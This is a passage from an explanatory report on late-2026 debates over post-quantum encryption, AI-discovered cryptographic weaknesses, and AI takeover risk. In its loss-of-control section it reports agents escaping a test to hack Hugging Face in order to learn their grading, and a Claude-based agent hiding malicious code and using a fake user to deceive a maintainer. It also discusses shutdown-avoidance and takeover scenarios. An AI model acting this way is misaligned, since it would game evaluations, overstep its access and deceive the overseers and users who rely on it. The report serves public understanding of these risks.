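Suppose a non-expert thinks there is an 80% chance that Kalai and Levin are right and the machine is impossible. If they are wrong, the chance of a machine by 2030 is 10%. The overall chance is then 20% of 10%, or 2%, which is above Valsorda's threshold of 1%. To get below that threshold, the non-expert would have to be more than 90% sure that the sceptics were right. So Valsorda is correct that people cannot dismiss the danger just because experts disagree. Since the switch takes years and many secrets must be kept for years afterwards, this is a strong argument for starting now.

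How quickly a bank should replace its encryption depends on the added cost of hurrying, the potential loss, and the chance that a quantum computer able to break the old encryption arrives before the work is done. Suppose the bank could finish in 2035 at a normal pace or in 2029 by hurrying, and that such a machine arriving between those dates would cost it $1 billion. If hurrying adds $20 million to the bill, it is worthwhile when the chance of a machine arriving in those six years is above 2%. If hurrying adds $200 million, the chance has to be above 20%.

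Valsorda acknowledges that hurrying has drawbacks. Engineers would have to force large signatures into systems that cannot easily hold them, and some secure hardware might not be ready in time. He would also give up hybrid signatures, which combine an old method with a new one so that a forger has to break both. If someone found a way to break the new method with an ordinary computer, hybrid signatures would still protect people until quantum computers arrived. Valsorda considers such a break unlikely and thinks the extra protection is not worth the delay. He may be right, but that is a separate judgment about the new mathematics, on which he again defers to specialists. The question came up again in the announcements of December 2026.

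His argument also depends on which experts a person listens to. The many warnings of 2026 were not independent. Valsorda cited Google, Oratomic and Aaronson, Aaronson relied on unnamed specialists, and Cloudflare relied on Google and Oratomic. A handful of people may have been behind most of the warnings. They had inside knowledge, but many also worked for organisations that were trying to build the machine and had reasons to believe they would succeed soon. Someone who counts each warning as separate evidence will be too confident about 2030, though not necessarily wrong to prepare for it.

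### Where things stood in November 2026

By November, the American standards agency NIST planned to discourage RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography after 2030 and to disallow them after 2035. Heffernan reports that the most important federal systems had to replace their encryption by the end of 2030 and their digital signatures by the end of 2031. IBM and Quantinuum both planned to have error-corrected machines in 2029, though neither had promised that its machine could break codes.

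The switch to post-quantum encryption was furthest along where a few large companies could make it for everyone. About 70% of the browser traffic reaching Cloudflare used it, mostly without users having to do anything. Cloudflare passes that traffic on to its customers' servers, and only about 15% of those supported it.

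## The encryption warnings of December 2026: urgent advice without details

In the first week of December 2026, the American government gave a new reason to hurry the switch to post-quantum cryptography. AI companies had found weaknesses in some of the encryption people already use, and nobody would say which kinds or how serious the weaknesses were. Some people concluded that the internet's encryption had already failed, while many security experts urged calm.

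### What Anthropic disclosed in July

The AI company Anthropic had faced an easier version of the problem that summer. Its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes two attacks that its model Claude Mythos Preview found. One was on HAWK, a post-quantum signature method that NIST was considering as a future standard. In about 60 hours, at a cost of roughly $100,000, the model found a shortcut that halves the strength of HAWK's keys.

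The second attack was on AES, the most widely used encryption of the older kind, in which both sides share one key. The standard version scrambles data in ten rounds, and researchers often test attacks on weaker versions with fewer rounds. The model's attack on a seven-round version was 200 to 800 times faster than earlier attacks but still far too slow to use.

Anthropic named both methods, published the attacks in full and explained that no software in use would have to change. It had told HAWK's inventors in June, before the public announcement. Publishing the details carried little risk, because nobody used HAWK yet and the full version of AES was still safe. The company added that researchers should consider what to do if a model found a weakness in encryption that people depend on, and by December Anthropic had found such a weakness.

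### Monday: the lattice results

In late November, rumours spread that AI was close to solving P versus NP, the famous mathematical question of whether every problem whose answer is easy to check is also easy to solve. A practical method for solving all such problems would break most encryption.

On Monday 30 November, Anthropic published a theoretical attack on lattices, the mathematics behind NIST's main post-quantum standards. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) quotes the company as saying that the results had no "practical, real-world consequences for today's security systems" but lowered its long-term confidence in some kinds of lattice. Before publishing the work, Anthropic showed it to a group of outside cryptographers, who did not consider it a threat to encryption in use.

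### Wednesday: two American statements

On 2 December, the NSA issued a press release advising the people who own, run or supply the government's most sensitive networks to "immediately accelerate" their switch to post-quantum cryptography. AI companies had told the government about "recent discoveries that impact the security of some cryptographic systems currently in use". The NSA wrote that these discoveries, alongside quantum computers, were "a significant threat to cryptographic systems protecting sensitive information". *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) reproduces the main passage of the release.

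The same day, the NSA, the White House cyber office and CISA, the American cybersecurity agency, issued a joint statement. After several paragraphs about American leadership in technology, they confirmed the discoveries. They wrote that recent advances in AI "do not present an immediate and widespread threat to that cryptography", but asked industry to upgrade "expeditiously".

The two statements are compatible. "Significant" describes how much a threat matters, while "immediate and widespread" describes how soon it will arrive and how many people it will affect. An attack that will take years to become practical can still be significant. The reassurance excluded only a threat that was both immediate and widespread, which left open the possibility that a rich government could already use an attack against a few targets. The agencies may not have intended this, but a worried reader could reasonably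 notice it.

The press release also had a specialist audience, the managers of classified networks, who protect secrets that may have to last for decades. The NSA reminded them that adversaries were already storing encrypted messages to read later. Otto (2026) reports in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* that new purchases for these networks had to use quantum-resistant methods from 1 January. A network manager could therefore read the press release as extra pressure to do something already scheduled. Most other people had never heard of the deadline, and saw only that America's code-breaking agency was telling people to hurry. Edoardo Persichetti, a cryptography researcher, told Paoletto in *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* that such a warning was "quite rare".

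Some journalists thought the government was contradicting itself. In *Confused by warnings?*, Kobie (2026) wrote that American security agencies could not agree on whether AI threatened encryption, although the NSA had signed both statements. According to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found* (2026), Reuters could not immediately reconcile the two statements either.

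Late that night, Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft, Oracle, Cloudflare, OpenAI and Anthropic backed the government's advice. In the two-sentence *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (Anthropic, 2026), they urged organisations to switch "as soon as possible" but did not mention any discovery or describe the danger. Large companies, several of them rivals, do not usually issue joint statements late at night. Oreskovic (2026), in *Amazon, Apple, OpenAI, Anthropic and other top AI and tech companies*, reported that many observers wondered whether the danger had already arrived.

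British officials were calmer. They confirmed that there was an undisclosed discovery but saw "no immediate threat". Richard Horne, who heads the National Cyber Security Centre, asked organisations with sensitive data or critical systems to speed up and recommended "a measured approach" for most others.

### Thursday: NIST and the Bitcoin developers

NIST, which sets the American encryption standards, posted a short statement late on Thursday afternoon. It said it had examined Anthropic's results and remained confident in its post-quantum standards (NIST, 2026). It told organisations to "aggressively accelerate" their switch to those standards, starting with their most important systems, and promised a faster timetable for retiring older encryption.

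The privacy and security researcher Christopher Soghoian notes in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (2026) that NIST named no algorithms and that its expression of confidence seemed to concern only Monday's lattice results. People who wanted to know what was wrong with today's encryption therefore learned almost nothing from the agency responsible for it.

About an hour before NIST posted its statement, nine Bitcoin developers announced that post-quantum signatures were now their top priority. In *Joint statement on post-quantum signature prioritization*, Poinsot, Fields, Sanders and colleagues (2026) wrote that they knew of no concrete attack and had "no non-public information", but felt it was time to act. They promised that by the end of January 2027 they would draft proposals to let people use Bitcoin without relying only on elliptic curves. The public would review them, and Bitcoin's users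 would decide whether to adopt them.

A year earlier, Adam Back and Nic Carter had argued about how publicly Bitcoin should prepare. The nine developers now publicly committed to a date, although they knew no more about the discoveries than anyone else. Their pledge is a good example of measured preparation. They distinguished what they knew from what they did not, and they promised only work that would be useful even if the new weaknesses did not affect Bitcoin, because quantum computers threaten its signatures anyway.

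### Saturday: the companies explain a little more

On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed that the government had been referring to their discoveries. In a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026), they wrote that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics of "some of the cryptography that protects the internet". They said the weaknesses had always existed, were not "an immediate threat to the public" and were unrelated to Monday's lattice results.

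| | Lattice results | Undisclosed weaknesses |
|---|---|---|
| Who found them | Anthropic | Anthropic and OpenAI, separately |
| What they affect | mathematics behind the new post-quantum standards | some encryption already in use |
| What the public can read | full papers | no methods and no names of algorithms |
| Who has assessed them in public | outside cryptographers and NIST | the companies and government agencies |
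| Whether post-quantum standards solve the problem | no, because the results concern those standards | yes, according to the companies |

Many people had confused the NSA's advice with the lattice results. Otto linked them, and Kobie described the advice as a response to the results. That explanation never made much sense, because the NSA was telling people to move quickly to the standards that the lattice results had cast some doubt on. Matishak and Martin were more careful and reported that the connection was unclear. They noticed on Wednesday that the NSA had mentioned "companies" in the plural and had left its advice on lattice methods unchanged.

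The companies also said that they now intended to finish switching their own systems to post-quantum cryptography in the first half of 2027, instead of in several years' time as they had planned. That is much earlier than Google's 2029 deadline, which had seemed aggressive in March. AI companies are tempting targets for spies, so a local shop may not need to move as fast. But their haste suggests that they took the weaknesses more seriously than the word "immediate" alone would indicate.

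### How people reacted

Some of the most alarming claims came from people who seemed likely to know. On Wednesday night, Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, wrote on X, "Do not ignore this. Do not underestimate it." He confirmed that the government's warning concerned something his company had been privately briefed on, and called it "a big deal". Sabin and Olson (2026) report in *Do not ignore this. Do not underestimate it* that he singled out RSA and elliptic curves when people asked which systems were at risk. In a post he later deleted, Prince suggested the findings were worse than a break of RSA-2048.

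Elon Musk told his followers on X that "older protocols are no longer secure", though he later tried to calm the markets. Segal, who studies cybersecurity policy at the Council on Foreign Relations, objected in *What the NSA's Post-Quantum Encryption Warning Really Means* that the government had explicitly denied an immediate and widespread threat. He thought social media had turned dull instructions about listing and replacing old equipment into a warning of imminent disaster.

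Sabin (2026) reports in *AI's growing "cry wolf" problem strikes again* that cryptocurrencies lost about $200 billion within 24 hours that week. Sabin also blames the encryption scare for a fall of more than 40% in Bitcoin's price since 4 September. Most of those three months came before the warnings, so the one-day loss is better evidence of their effect, though it too may have had other causes.

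People who sold Bitcoin may have been acting sensibly rather than panicking. Bitcoin's signatures rely on elliptic curves, which a well-informed executive had just told people to assume were affected. Anyone who saw even a 10% chance that thieves would soon be able to forge signatures had a good reason to sell. Saturday's statement did not say whether elliptic curves were safe. The Rupture Brief reports that Bitcoin rose from about $43,300 to almost $44,700 after the statement and lost the gain by mid-afternoon.

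Other experts urged calm. Rob Joyce, a former NSA official, wrote that people were reading too much into the announcements and that the switch was a strategic priority and not an emergency. Geller (2026), in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*, found experts who saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption but still wanted businesses to move quickly. Persichetti said ordinary people did not have to do anything, because they don't design the systems.

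By Saturday the government was trying to calm people too. Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026) took the title of *The world is not ending* from an American official, who also assured them that nobody was draining bank accounts and that people did not need to hoard food.

Sabin worries that fewer people will believe the next warning. In October, experts feared that bugs in PHP, a programming language that many websites use, would bring down much of the internet, but the bugs turned out to be much harder to exploit than the early warnings suggested. It is too early to call the December warnings another false alarm, though they may look like one. The claim that all encryption had collapsed was wrong, but the government's actual claim, that some encryption in use has a weakness and that organisations should replace it sooner, may well be right.

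### Whether to withhold the details

Caputo and colleagues describe the problem as warning the public "without fueling panic or helping adversaries". The two aims conflict because the details that would help people judge how worried to be could also help an attacker.

The main argument for secrecy is that attackers can use a new method as soon as they learn of it, while most organisations need years to replace their encryption. Even the name of the weak algorithm could help an attacker. The HAWK attack shows that a capable model can sometimes find a new weakness in days for the price of an expensive car, so a rival laboratory that knew where to look might soon find this one. Anthropic and OpenAI restricted access to their findings and withheld their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries. They also noted that laboratories outside the United States are doing such research.

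Soghoian thinks silence is also dangerous, because people panic without solid information. He expects panic to produce a rushed version of the year 2000 computer repairs, without the years of planning and testing that those had. A hurried change to encryption can itself bring down important systems.

Secrecy also makes it harder to decide what to fix first. Suppose a bank has 1,000 systems to upgrade and can manage 200 a year, and that 400 of them use the weak algorithm. If the bank knows which algorithm is weak, it can replace those 400 in two years; otherwise, it may not reach the last of them until the end of the fifth year. Naming the algorithm could make the bank safe three years earlier, which would be worthwhile unless it brought the first attacks forward by more than three years. But if 900 systems used the weak algorithm, naming it would save only six months. The case for secrecy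 is therefore stronger for an algorithm that almost everyone uses, provided that attackers cannot guess which one it is.

The NSA's guidance told the managers of sensitive networks to find and remove several methods, including some that websites and cryptocurrencies use. Their inclusion did not prove they were weak, because the government had never approved them for those networks. But Filippo Valsorda, the engineer who had called for urgency in April, inferred from the list that the discovery might be an attack on common 256-bit elliptic curves that works on ordinary computers. Bruce Schneier then reported that a reliable source had told him one such curve, P-256, was "broken". Neither the companies nor the government has confirmed this. If it is true, skilled attackers could have made the same inference as Valsorda, while a cautious bank still had no official answer to act on.

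Schneier warned that cryptographers use the word "broken" differently from other people. The best published attack on a 256-bit curve with ordinary computers takes about 2¹²⁸ steps. Cryptographers would call the curve broken if someone found an attack that took 2¹⁰⁰ steps, but a billion computers each doing a billion steps a second would still need about 40,000 years to run it. If the attack took 2⁸⁰ steps, the same computers would need two weeks, and a rumour that a curve is broken could refer to either attack.

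Soghoian also argues that the NSA should not decide what the public hears. The agency protects American secrets but also reads other countries' messages, so it can benefit from a weakness that stays hidden. Since the weaknesses have always existed, he asks whether the NSA already knew about them. He has no evidence that it did, but people who suspect so have less reason to trust its reassurances. He also cites a Reuters report of 6 December that the NSA had shut down the companies' AI research on cryptography and wanted a "first look" at the findings of any that continued. Soghoian thinks stopping such research is unwise and would not work. On Saturday, Anthropic and OpenAI similarly cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research would not prevent adversaries from making the same discoveries.

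Soghoian proposes briefing independent cryptographers and letting them talk, with NIST rather than the NSA speaking for the government. This would make it easier to warn people without helping attackers. Outside cryptographers reviewed the lattice results, and their judgment gave the public a reason to believe Anthropic's reassurance. A similar group could examine the undisclosed weaknesses and say roughly how practical an attack would be without naming the algorithm. As he understands it, the experts who know about the weaknesses have instead had to promise secrecy. Google found another compromise in March, when it published a proof that its quantum attack existed but withheld the method. That approach would still reveal which algorithm is weak, so it is less suitable if the name alone is dangerous.

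The companies and the government probably had good reasons to keep the method secret, and may have had good reasons to withhold the name. They had much less reason to wait until Saturday to explain that the weaknesses were unrelated to the lattice results and did not affect the post-quantum standards. Releasing those two facts earlier would have given an attacker little beyond what the NSA's guidance already suggested, and would have prevented much of the confusion on Wednesday.

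### What remained unknown

By 7 December 2026, neither the companies nor the government had said which algorithms were weak, how long an attack would take, or whether it needed a quantum computer. The public therefore could not tell whether a well-equipped government could already use the weaknesses or whether they were a step towards a future attack. Outsiders also did not know whether another country had found them first, which would affect how useful the secrecy was.

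It was also unclear whether the weaknesses endangered messages that spies had already copied, which faster upgrades could not protect. NIST had not yet published its faster timetable, so organisations had urgent advice but no new official deadline.

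## Loss of control over AI: a dispute over both the odds and the date

The AI models that found the encryption weaknesses were following researchers' instructions, but other warnings concern AI systems that stop doing what people ask. The worst outcome people fear is an AI takeover, in which AI systems gain control over human affairs against human wishes.

Many who warn about an AI takeover reject the idea that it is unlikely and distant. In November 2026 Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, told an audience in Toronto that there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". As Wells reported in *Driverless* (2026), Christiano meant a situation in which AI systems "call the shots" on Earth and a president would be as powerless to stop them as a private citizen would be to stop the US military. He thought it reasonably likely that many people would die during the takeover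 or soon afterwards.

### How people could lose control

Developers train a modern AI model by rewarding it for answers that score well, rather than writing its goals into it line by line. Christiano helped to develop one of the main methods, which trains models on people's ratings of their answers. A model trained this way can learn to get high ratings without learning to help people.

Suppose a company tells a very capable AI system to increase sales. The system cannot do that if someone switches it off, and it could do it better with more money and computers. Almost any other goal would also give it a reason to avoid being switched off and to gather resources. Researchers call this instrumental convergence. The argument describes what a capable system would have reason to do if it pursued a goal single-mindedly, but leaves open whether real systems will be that single-minded or would succeed.

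Some evidence about real systems came in 2026. Hundreds of OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves, got onto the internet during a test and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) write in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* that the agents were trying to find out how the test was grading them. In Toronto, Christiano described another case, which Shivaune Field (2026) recounts in *'Sock puppets'*. During a British government test, an agent based on Anthropic's Claude posted malicious code on a site where programmers share software. When a human maintainer got in its way, the agent hid what it had done and used a fake user to argue that the code was acceptable.

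These agents deceived people and broke into computers to complete a task, but they did not take over anything. A takeover would also require AI systems that people could not stop. *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* (Gibbs, 2026) covers a lecture in which Christiano suggested how that might happen. A capable system, he said, could recruit human allies and spread confusion, so that ordinary people could not tell whether the AI, a company or their own government was causing the trouble. Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate who hosted the lectures, compared people supervising a much more intelligent system to a five-year-old supervising a very tough adult.

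### From speculation to a three-year warning

In the early 2010s, loss of control over AI was discussed mainly by philosophers such as Nick Bostrom, who reasoned about machines that nobody knew how to build. The idea reached a much wider public in 2023. That March, an open letter called for a pause in training the largest models. In May, many leading researchers signed a one-sentence statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority, like preventing pandemics and nuclear war. The statement gave no probability or date, so people who disagreed about both could sign it.

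Most experts of that period thought very capable AI was a long way off. Severin Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, cites older surveys in which the median estimate for when AI would surpass human performance was about 2060. Yet roughly 40% of the researchers in one large survey gave AI more than a 10% chance of leading to a catastrophe. The typical researcher saw the danger as serious and uncertain, and thought there were decades to prepare for it.

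Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, thought at the time that a pause made little sense because the models of 2023 were too weak to teach anyone much about the danger. He later compared studying them to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), he complained that "some of the least sensible voices" had become the most prominent in 2023 and 2024. He wrote that they had called for extreme measures without the evidence to justify them, and that this made a backlash inevitable.

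Eight months later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) asked the whole industry to slow down and gave two reasons. First, AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its own successors. Second, the attack on Hugging Face had convinced him that a more capable group of agents with similar faults could do catastrophic damage. He worried that within 6 to 12 months such a group might be able to hijack computers across the entire internet, which would be a disaster but would still fall short of a takeover.

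### The case for alarm

Christiano used to lead OpenAI's research on alignment, which means making AI systems pursue the goals people intend, and he recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation. He says he speaks only for himself. He said in a podcast interview that the risk of an AI takeover over the next year was "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk", according to *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026). He also saw about a one in three chance that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, would arrive within a year unless the industry slowed down.

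If a takeover would require superintelligence and would follow it quickly, these two figures imply about a 30% chance of a takeover once superintelligence exists. Someone who accepted Christiano's date but thought people would keep control 99 times out of 100 would put the risk for the year at about 0.3%. Someone who accepted the 30% but gave superintelligence only a 3% chance of arriving that soon would put the risk at about 1%. Both would reject Christiano's 10%, but they would need different evidence to change their minds.

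Christiano told his Toronto audience that a takeover in the next three years was "something like a coin flip" if development continued as fast as possible. He hoped governments would intervene and lower the real risk. If they do and no takeover happens, the preparedness paradox will make it impossible to tell whether his estimate was right.

The subtitle of Wells's article says that, according to a top researcher, AI "will probably kill most of us". The researcher, Christiano, had said that an AI accident was the most likely reason most people in the room would die. The most likely cause of death can still have a probability below 50%. If an AI takeover had a 50% chance of happening, and a 60% chance of killing most people if it did, the chance of dying in one would be roughly 30%. That could be higher than the chance of dying from any single disease, but it would be too low to justify "probably".

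Christiano wants AI companies to stop improving their training methods until they can protect them from theft. He said "extremely unsophisticated actors" had recently got inside the systems of both OpenAI and Anthropic. If a company slows down for safety after a rival has stolen its methods, the rival can race ahead. He thinks securing the methods could take 6 to 12 months, and he sees a meaningful risk of AI takeover within the same period. If he is right, starting this work immediately is not enough, and someone also has to delay the danger. The companies he is warning could do that because they are building the AI, whereas a bank cannot delay the arrival of a quantum computer. He admits that few people share his view.

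Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, are more certain of disaster. Their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that current training methods cannot reliably give a superintelligent system the goals its makers want. They say that a system with other goals would have no reason to keep people alive, and that its makers would not get a second try. They want an international ban on building superintelligence. They are much more confident about what would happen than about when, so a later date would not change their conclusion.

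Their near-certainty is hard to justify, because it requires every step of the argument to be almost certain. If there are five steps and each is 90% likely to be right, the conclusion is only about 59% likely. But finding a doubtful step does not show that the danger is small, since a 59% chance of extinction, or even a 5% chance, would be a good reason to stop.

### The case for resilience

The best-known alternative is the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They also call electricity and the internet "normal," so the word does not mean that AI is unimportant. They object to treating AI as something like a separate species, whether people expect it to save the world or end it.

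Their main argument is that technology changes society only as fast as people and organisations can adapt. A hospital might buy an AI system in a day but would need years to test it, retrain staff and settle who is responsible for mistakes. In November 2026, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) restated this view in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* and announced a research organisation to work on it. They wrote that alignment was only one of many defences society needs, and that the most neglected was resilience, the ability to withstand and recover from harm, which "must become central".

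To see why several defences might help, suppose there is a 20% chance that alignment fails and an AI system tries to do something catastrophic. Three other defences, such as limits on its access, monitoring and well-protected software, each have a 50% chance of stopping it. If they fail independently, the chance of catastrophe falls to 2.5%. If whatever defeats one also defeats the other two, it falls only to 10%. People who expect a takeover fear the second case, because a highly intelligent system might look for a weakness that all the defences share.

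The argument about slow adoption is good evidence against sudden economic change but weaker evidence against a takeover. The agents that attacked Hugging Face did not have to wait for an organisation to adopt them. Kapoor and Narayanan responded to such incidents in a 13,000-word essay in September, offered as a middle ground between the cybersecurity and AI safety communities. They noted that AI safety researchers had mostly treated the incidents as a crisis for alignment. The incidents were also failures to isolate and monitor the agents, a kind of problem that engineers have more experience fixing.

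Kapoor and Narayanan recommend measured preparation, much of which would be worth doing even if no AI system ever tried to take over. For example, securing software against AI agents also protects it from human criminals. The main weakness is that this preparation takes a long time. Resilience depends on changing the same slow institutions that delay AI's effects, so if Christiano's dates are right, much of the work would finish too late.

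### The case for dismissal

Some sceptics' view that AI is mostly a failed product has become harder to defend. In *How accurate have Ed Zitron's AI skeptic predictions been?*, the programmer danluu checks the predictions of Zitron, a prominent critic who called Meta "kind of a dying company" in November 2024. Meta's revenue rose by 22% in 2025, to $201 billion.

A better argument for dismissing the risk is that AI is powerful, but talk of a takeover draws attention to the wrong problem. Sinha (2026), in *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?*, thinks that utopian hype and panic about "rogue synthetic minds" both mislead the public and lead to bad laws. By Sinha's count, such a panic has dominated discussion at least once a year since the 2023 letter. O'Sullivan (2025), in *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, criticises technology leaders who present superintelligence as inevitable and themselves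 as the only people who can make it safe. Some of the experts in Severin Field's survey were more worried about companies using AI unethically, or about slow harms such as fake news and growing inequality.

Sceptics can also point to earlier predictions that failed. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks prominent public forecasts, and of the five it had settled by August 2026, only one had come true. The misses included Hinton's prediction that AI would make radiologists obsolete and Elon Musk's prediction that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. People who remember these misses have a reason to discount new predictions from the same forecasters.

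But present harms and a future takeover could both be real. People who distrust AI companies and people who fear a takeover might even want some of the same rules, such as independent audits. Sinha has a point that "rogue mind" is a misleading name for a program that broke into computers to learn how a test was scored, but the break-in still happened.

### Amodei, Sacks and "regulatory capture"

Amodei describes the danger in terms close to alarm but recommends something closer to measured preparation. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. He proposed a law that would require risk assessments, outside testing and independent evaluators inside AI companies. The law would also limit how fast companies could use AI to build better AI, by making them wait 60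 to 90 days before a new model could help develop the next one.

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, told CBS News in September that "this is becoming a panic" (CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*). But he also told worried companies to slow down without asking for anything in return, according to Constantin's *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (2026). He would rather rely on product liability, which makes companies pay for the harm their products do, than have the government approve models. When Amodei published his November plan, Sacks called it "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry bends regulation to its own advantage (AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits*, 2026).

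There are grounds to suspect self-interest. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow and was preparing to sell shares to the public. Amodei wrote that coordinated pacing would give companies time "without sacrificing commercial advantage". A rule that kept every company in its present position would benefit the leader. But the proposed wait would most hurt the company whose new models were best at building their successors, which may well be Anthropic.

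Sacks also reasonably asks why a company that fears its own product does not simply slow down. Amodei answers that one company slowing down would not stop its rivals. Anthropic has taken the first step of his plan without waiting for a law, by giving outside evaluators the kind of access employees have. Liability would be a poor substitute for the rest of the plan. It gives companies a good incentive to prevent harms they could pay for, but no court could make a company pay for an AI takeover.

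Neither the suspicion nor the answer to it shows how likely a takeover is. Politicians may have stopped listening anyway. In October, Curi (2026) reported in *Washington's message to AI execs* that lawmakers and officials were losing patience with AI leaders and saw them as a growing political liability.

### "AI 2027" and the year in its title

The scenario *AI 2027* puts a date on such a warning. In it, AI takes over all programming at a leading company and then develops into superintelligence, both within 2027. The title refers to the year Daniel Kokotajlo considered most likely, not his median estimate.

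Progress at first seemed slower than the scenario had predicted. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) calculated in February 2026 that the things they could measure had moved at about 65% of the predicted pace. At that rate, the rapid advance to superintelligence would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029. They later raised their estimate of the pace to about 75%.

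By then Kokotajlo had given a median forecast of 2030 for a related event, and the title made the team easy to mock. OpenAI's GPT-5 had also disappointed many people in August 2025. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) warned that this disappointment was a poor reason to adopt their view, which did not depend on how good any one model was.

Kokotajlo's forecasts are hard to compare because they concern different events.

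| When he gave it | Event | Kokotajlo's forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | the advance described in *AI 2027* | most likely 2027, median 2028 |
| Early 2026 | AI matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | median 2030 |
| April 2026 | AI can replace a leading company's programmers | median mid-2028, previously late 2029 |
| August 2026 | AI can replace the best human AI researchers | 50% chance before 2029 |
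| November 2026 | AI can replace the best human AI researchers | probably in 2027 |

His apparent move from 2027 to 2030 and back again comes partly from comparing forecasts of different events. AI should be able to replace programmers before it can match experts at everything, so his April date would have been earlier than 2030 even if he had not changed his mind. He had changed it a little, as AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) explains. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) said in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their dates had become only slightly earlier. The dates changed sharply in the next three months.

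The main cause was a report by METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI. It had spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026). The company's models had been gaining about 15 points a year on a combined score from many tests, but since October 2025 they had gained about 29 points a year, 1.9 times the earlier pace. METR guessed that AI's help with research now accounted for about 80% of the increase. Since 80% of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7, that help alone would make progress roughly 1.7 times as fast as before. Under the forecasters' own model, the chance of so large an effect by November had been less than 4%.

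Lifland and colleagues responded by changing their forecast dates. They expected AI to replace the best AI researchers in 2027 and gave a 35–65% chance that AI would surpass top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. They called for an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. Kokotajlo wrote on X that he felt fear, sadness and anger.

This was a large change to base mainly on one report about one company. When METR tried other assumptions about how hard the tests were, its estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace. At 1.1, AI would be speeding up progress by only about 8%. METR described the 80% as a guess. It also removed from the public version its evidence that faster growth in computing power could not explain the change, so outsiders cannot check that step. The forecasters tried several methods, which gave dates from February 2027 to the middle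 of 2028, but they could not say with confidence why their model had been wrong in August.

Christiano cited METR's findings too, so his warning and the new forecasts are not fully independent. He also relied on evidence of his own, including the hundreds of mathematical results that AI systems had produced in about a month.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, thought the new dates were closer to the truth but worried that some people were overreacting. He put the chance of AI replacing the best AI researchers in 2027 at somewhat below 50%. He distinguished that event from three others, each with its own date: the point at which people can no longer change the outcome, an open takeover, and everyone's death. He thought it possible but unlikely that humanity would lose control in 2027. He considered a plan bad if it needs more time than that or works only if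 everything happens in 2027.

The mockery was partly deserved, because the team put a single year in the title of a forecast that covered many. But the later dates did not show that the scenario was impossible. It also remains unproven despite the November forecasts, because 2027 is still in the future.

### What Todd's scores show

In October 2026 the writer Benjamin Todd compared 18 months of AI forecasts, including his own mistaken ones, with what had happened. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) found that the public and superforecasters (people with the best records at predicting world events) had underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still expected slower progress than occurred.

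| What they forecast | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of difficult mathematics | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | reached in April 2026 |
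| Combined yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics | about 2054 (median of over 1,000 researchers) | September 2026 |

Only company leaders were mostly too optimistic. Todd suggests that when these leaders promised something in six months, people should have expected it to take six to 18 months. This fits the AI Forecast Ledger's results better than it may seem, because the ledger collects the most prominent predictions, and three of its four misses came from company leaders who expected things too soon.

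These results are strong evidence against the claim that very capable AI is too far away to worry about, but weaker evidence about its effects on society. Todd, like most forecasters, expected that AI would not have large effects on employment or economic output by now, and it has not. That supports Narayanan and Kapoor's view that organisations change slowly.

The scores cannot show how likely a takeover is. A mathematics test measures what a system can do, and a system people fully control could score as well as one about to escape. Forecasters who underestimated progress in mathematics may have underestimated or overestimated the risk of takeover, and nobody can score those forecasts because no takeover has happened. Todd's evidence should therefore change when a person expects highly capable AI to arrive, but it gives little reason to change their estimate of what would happen afterwards.

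### What separates the experts

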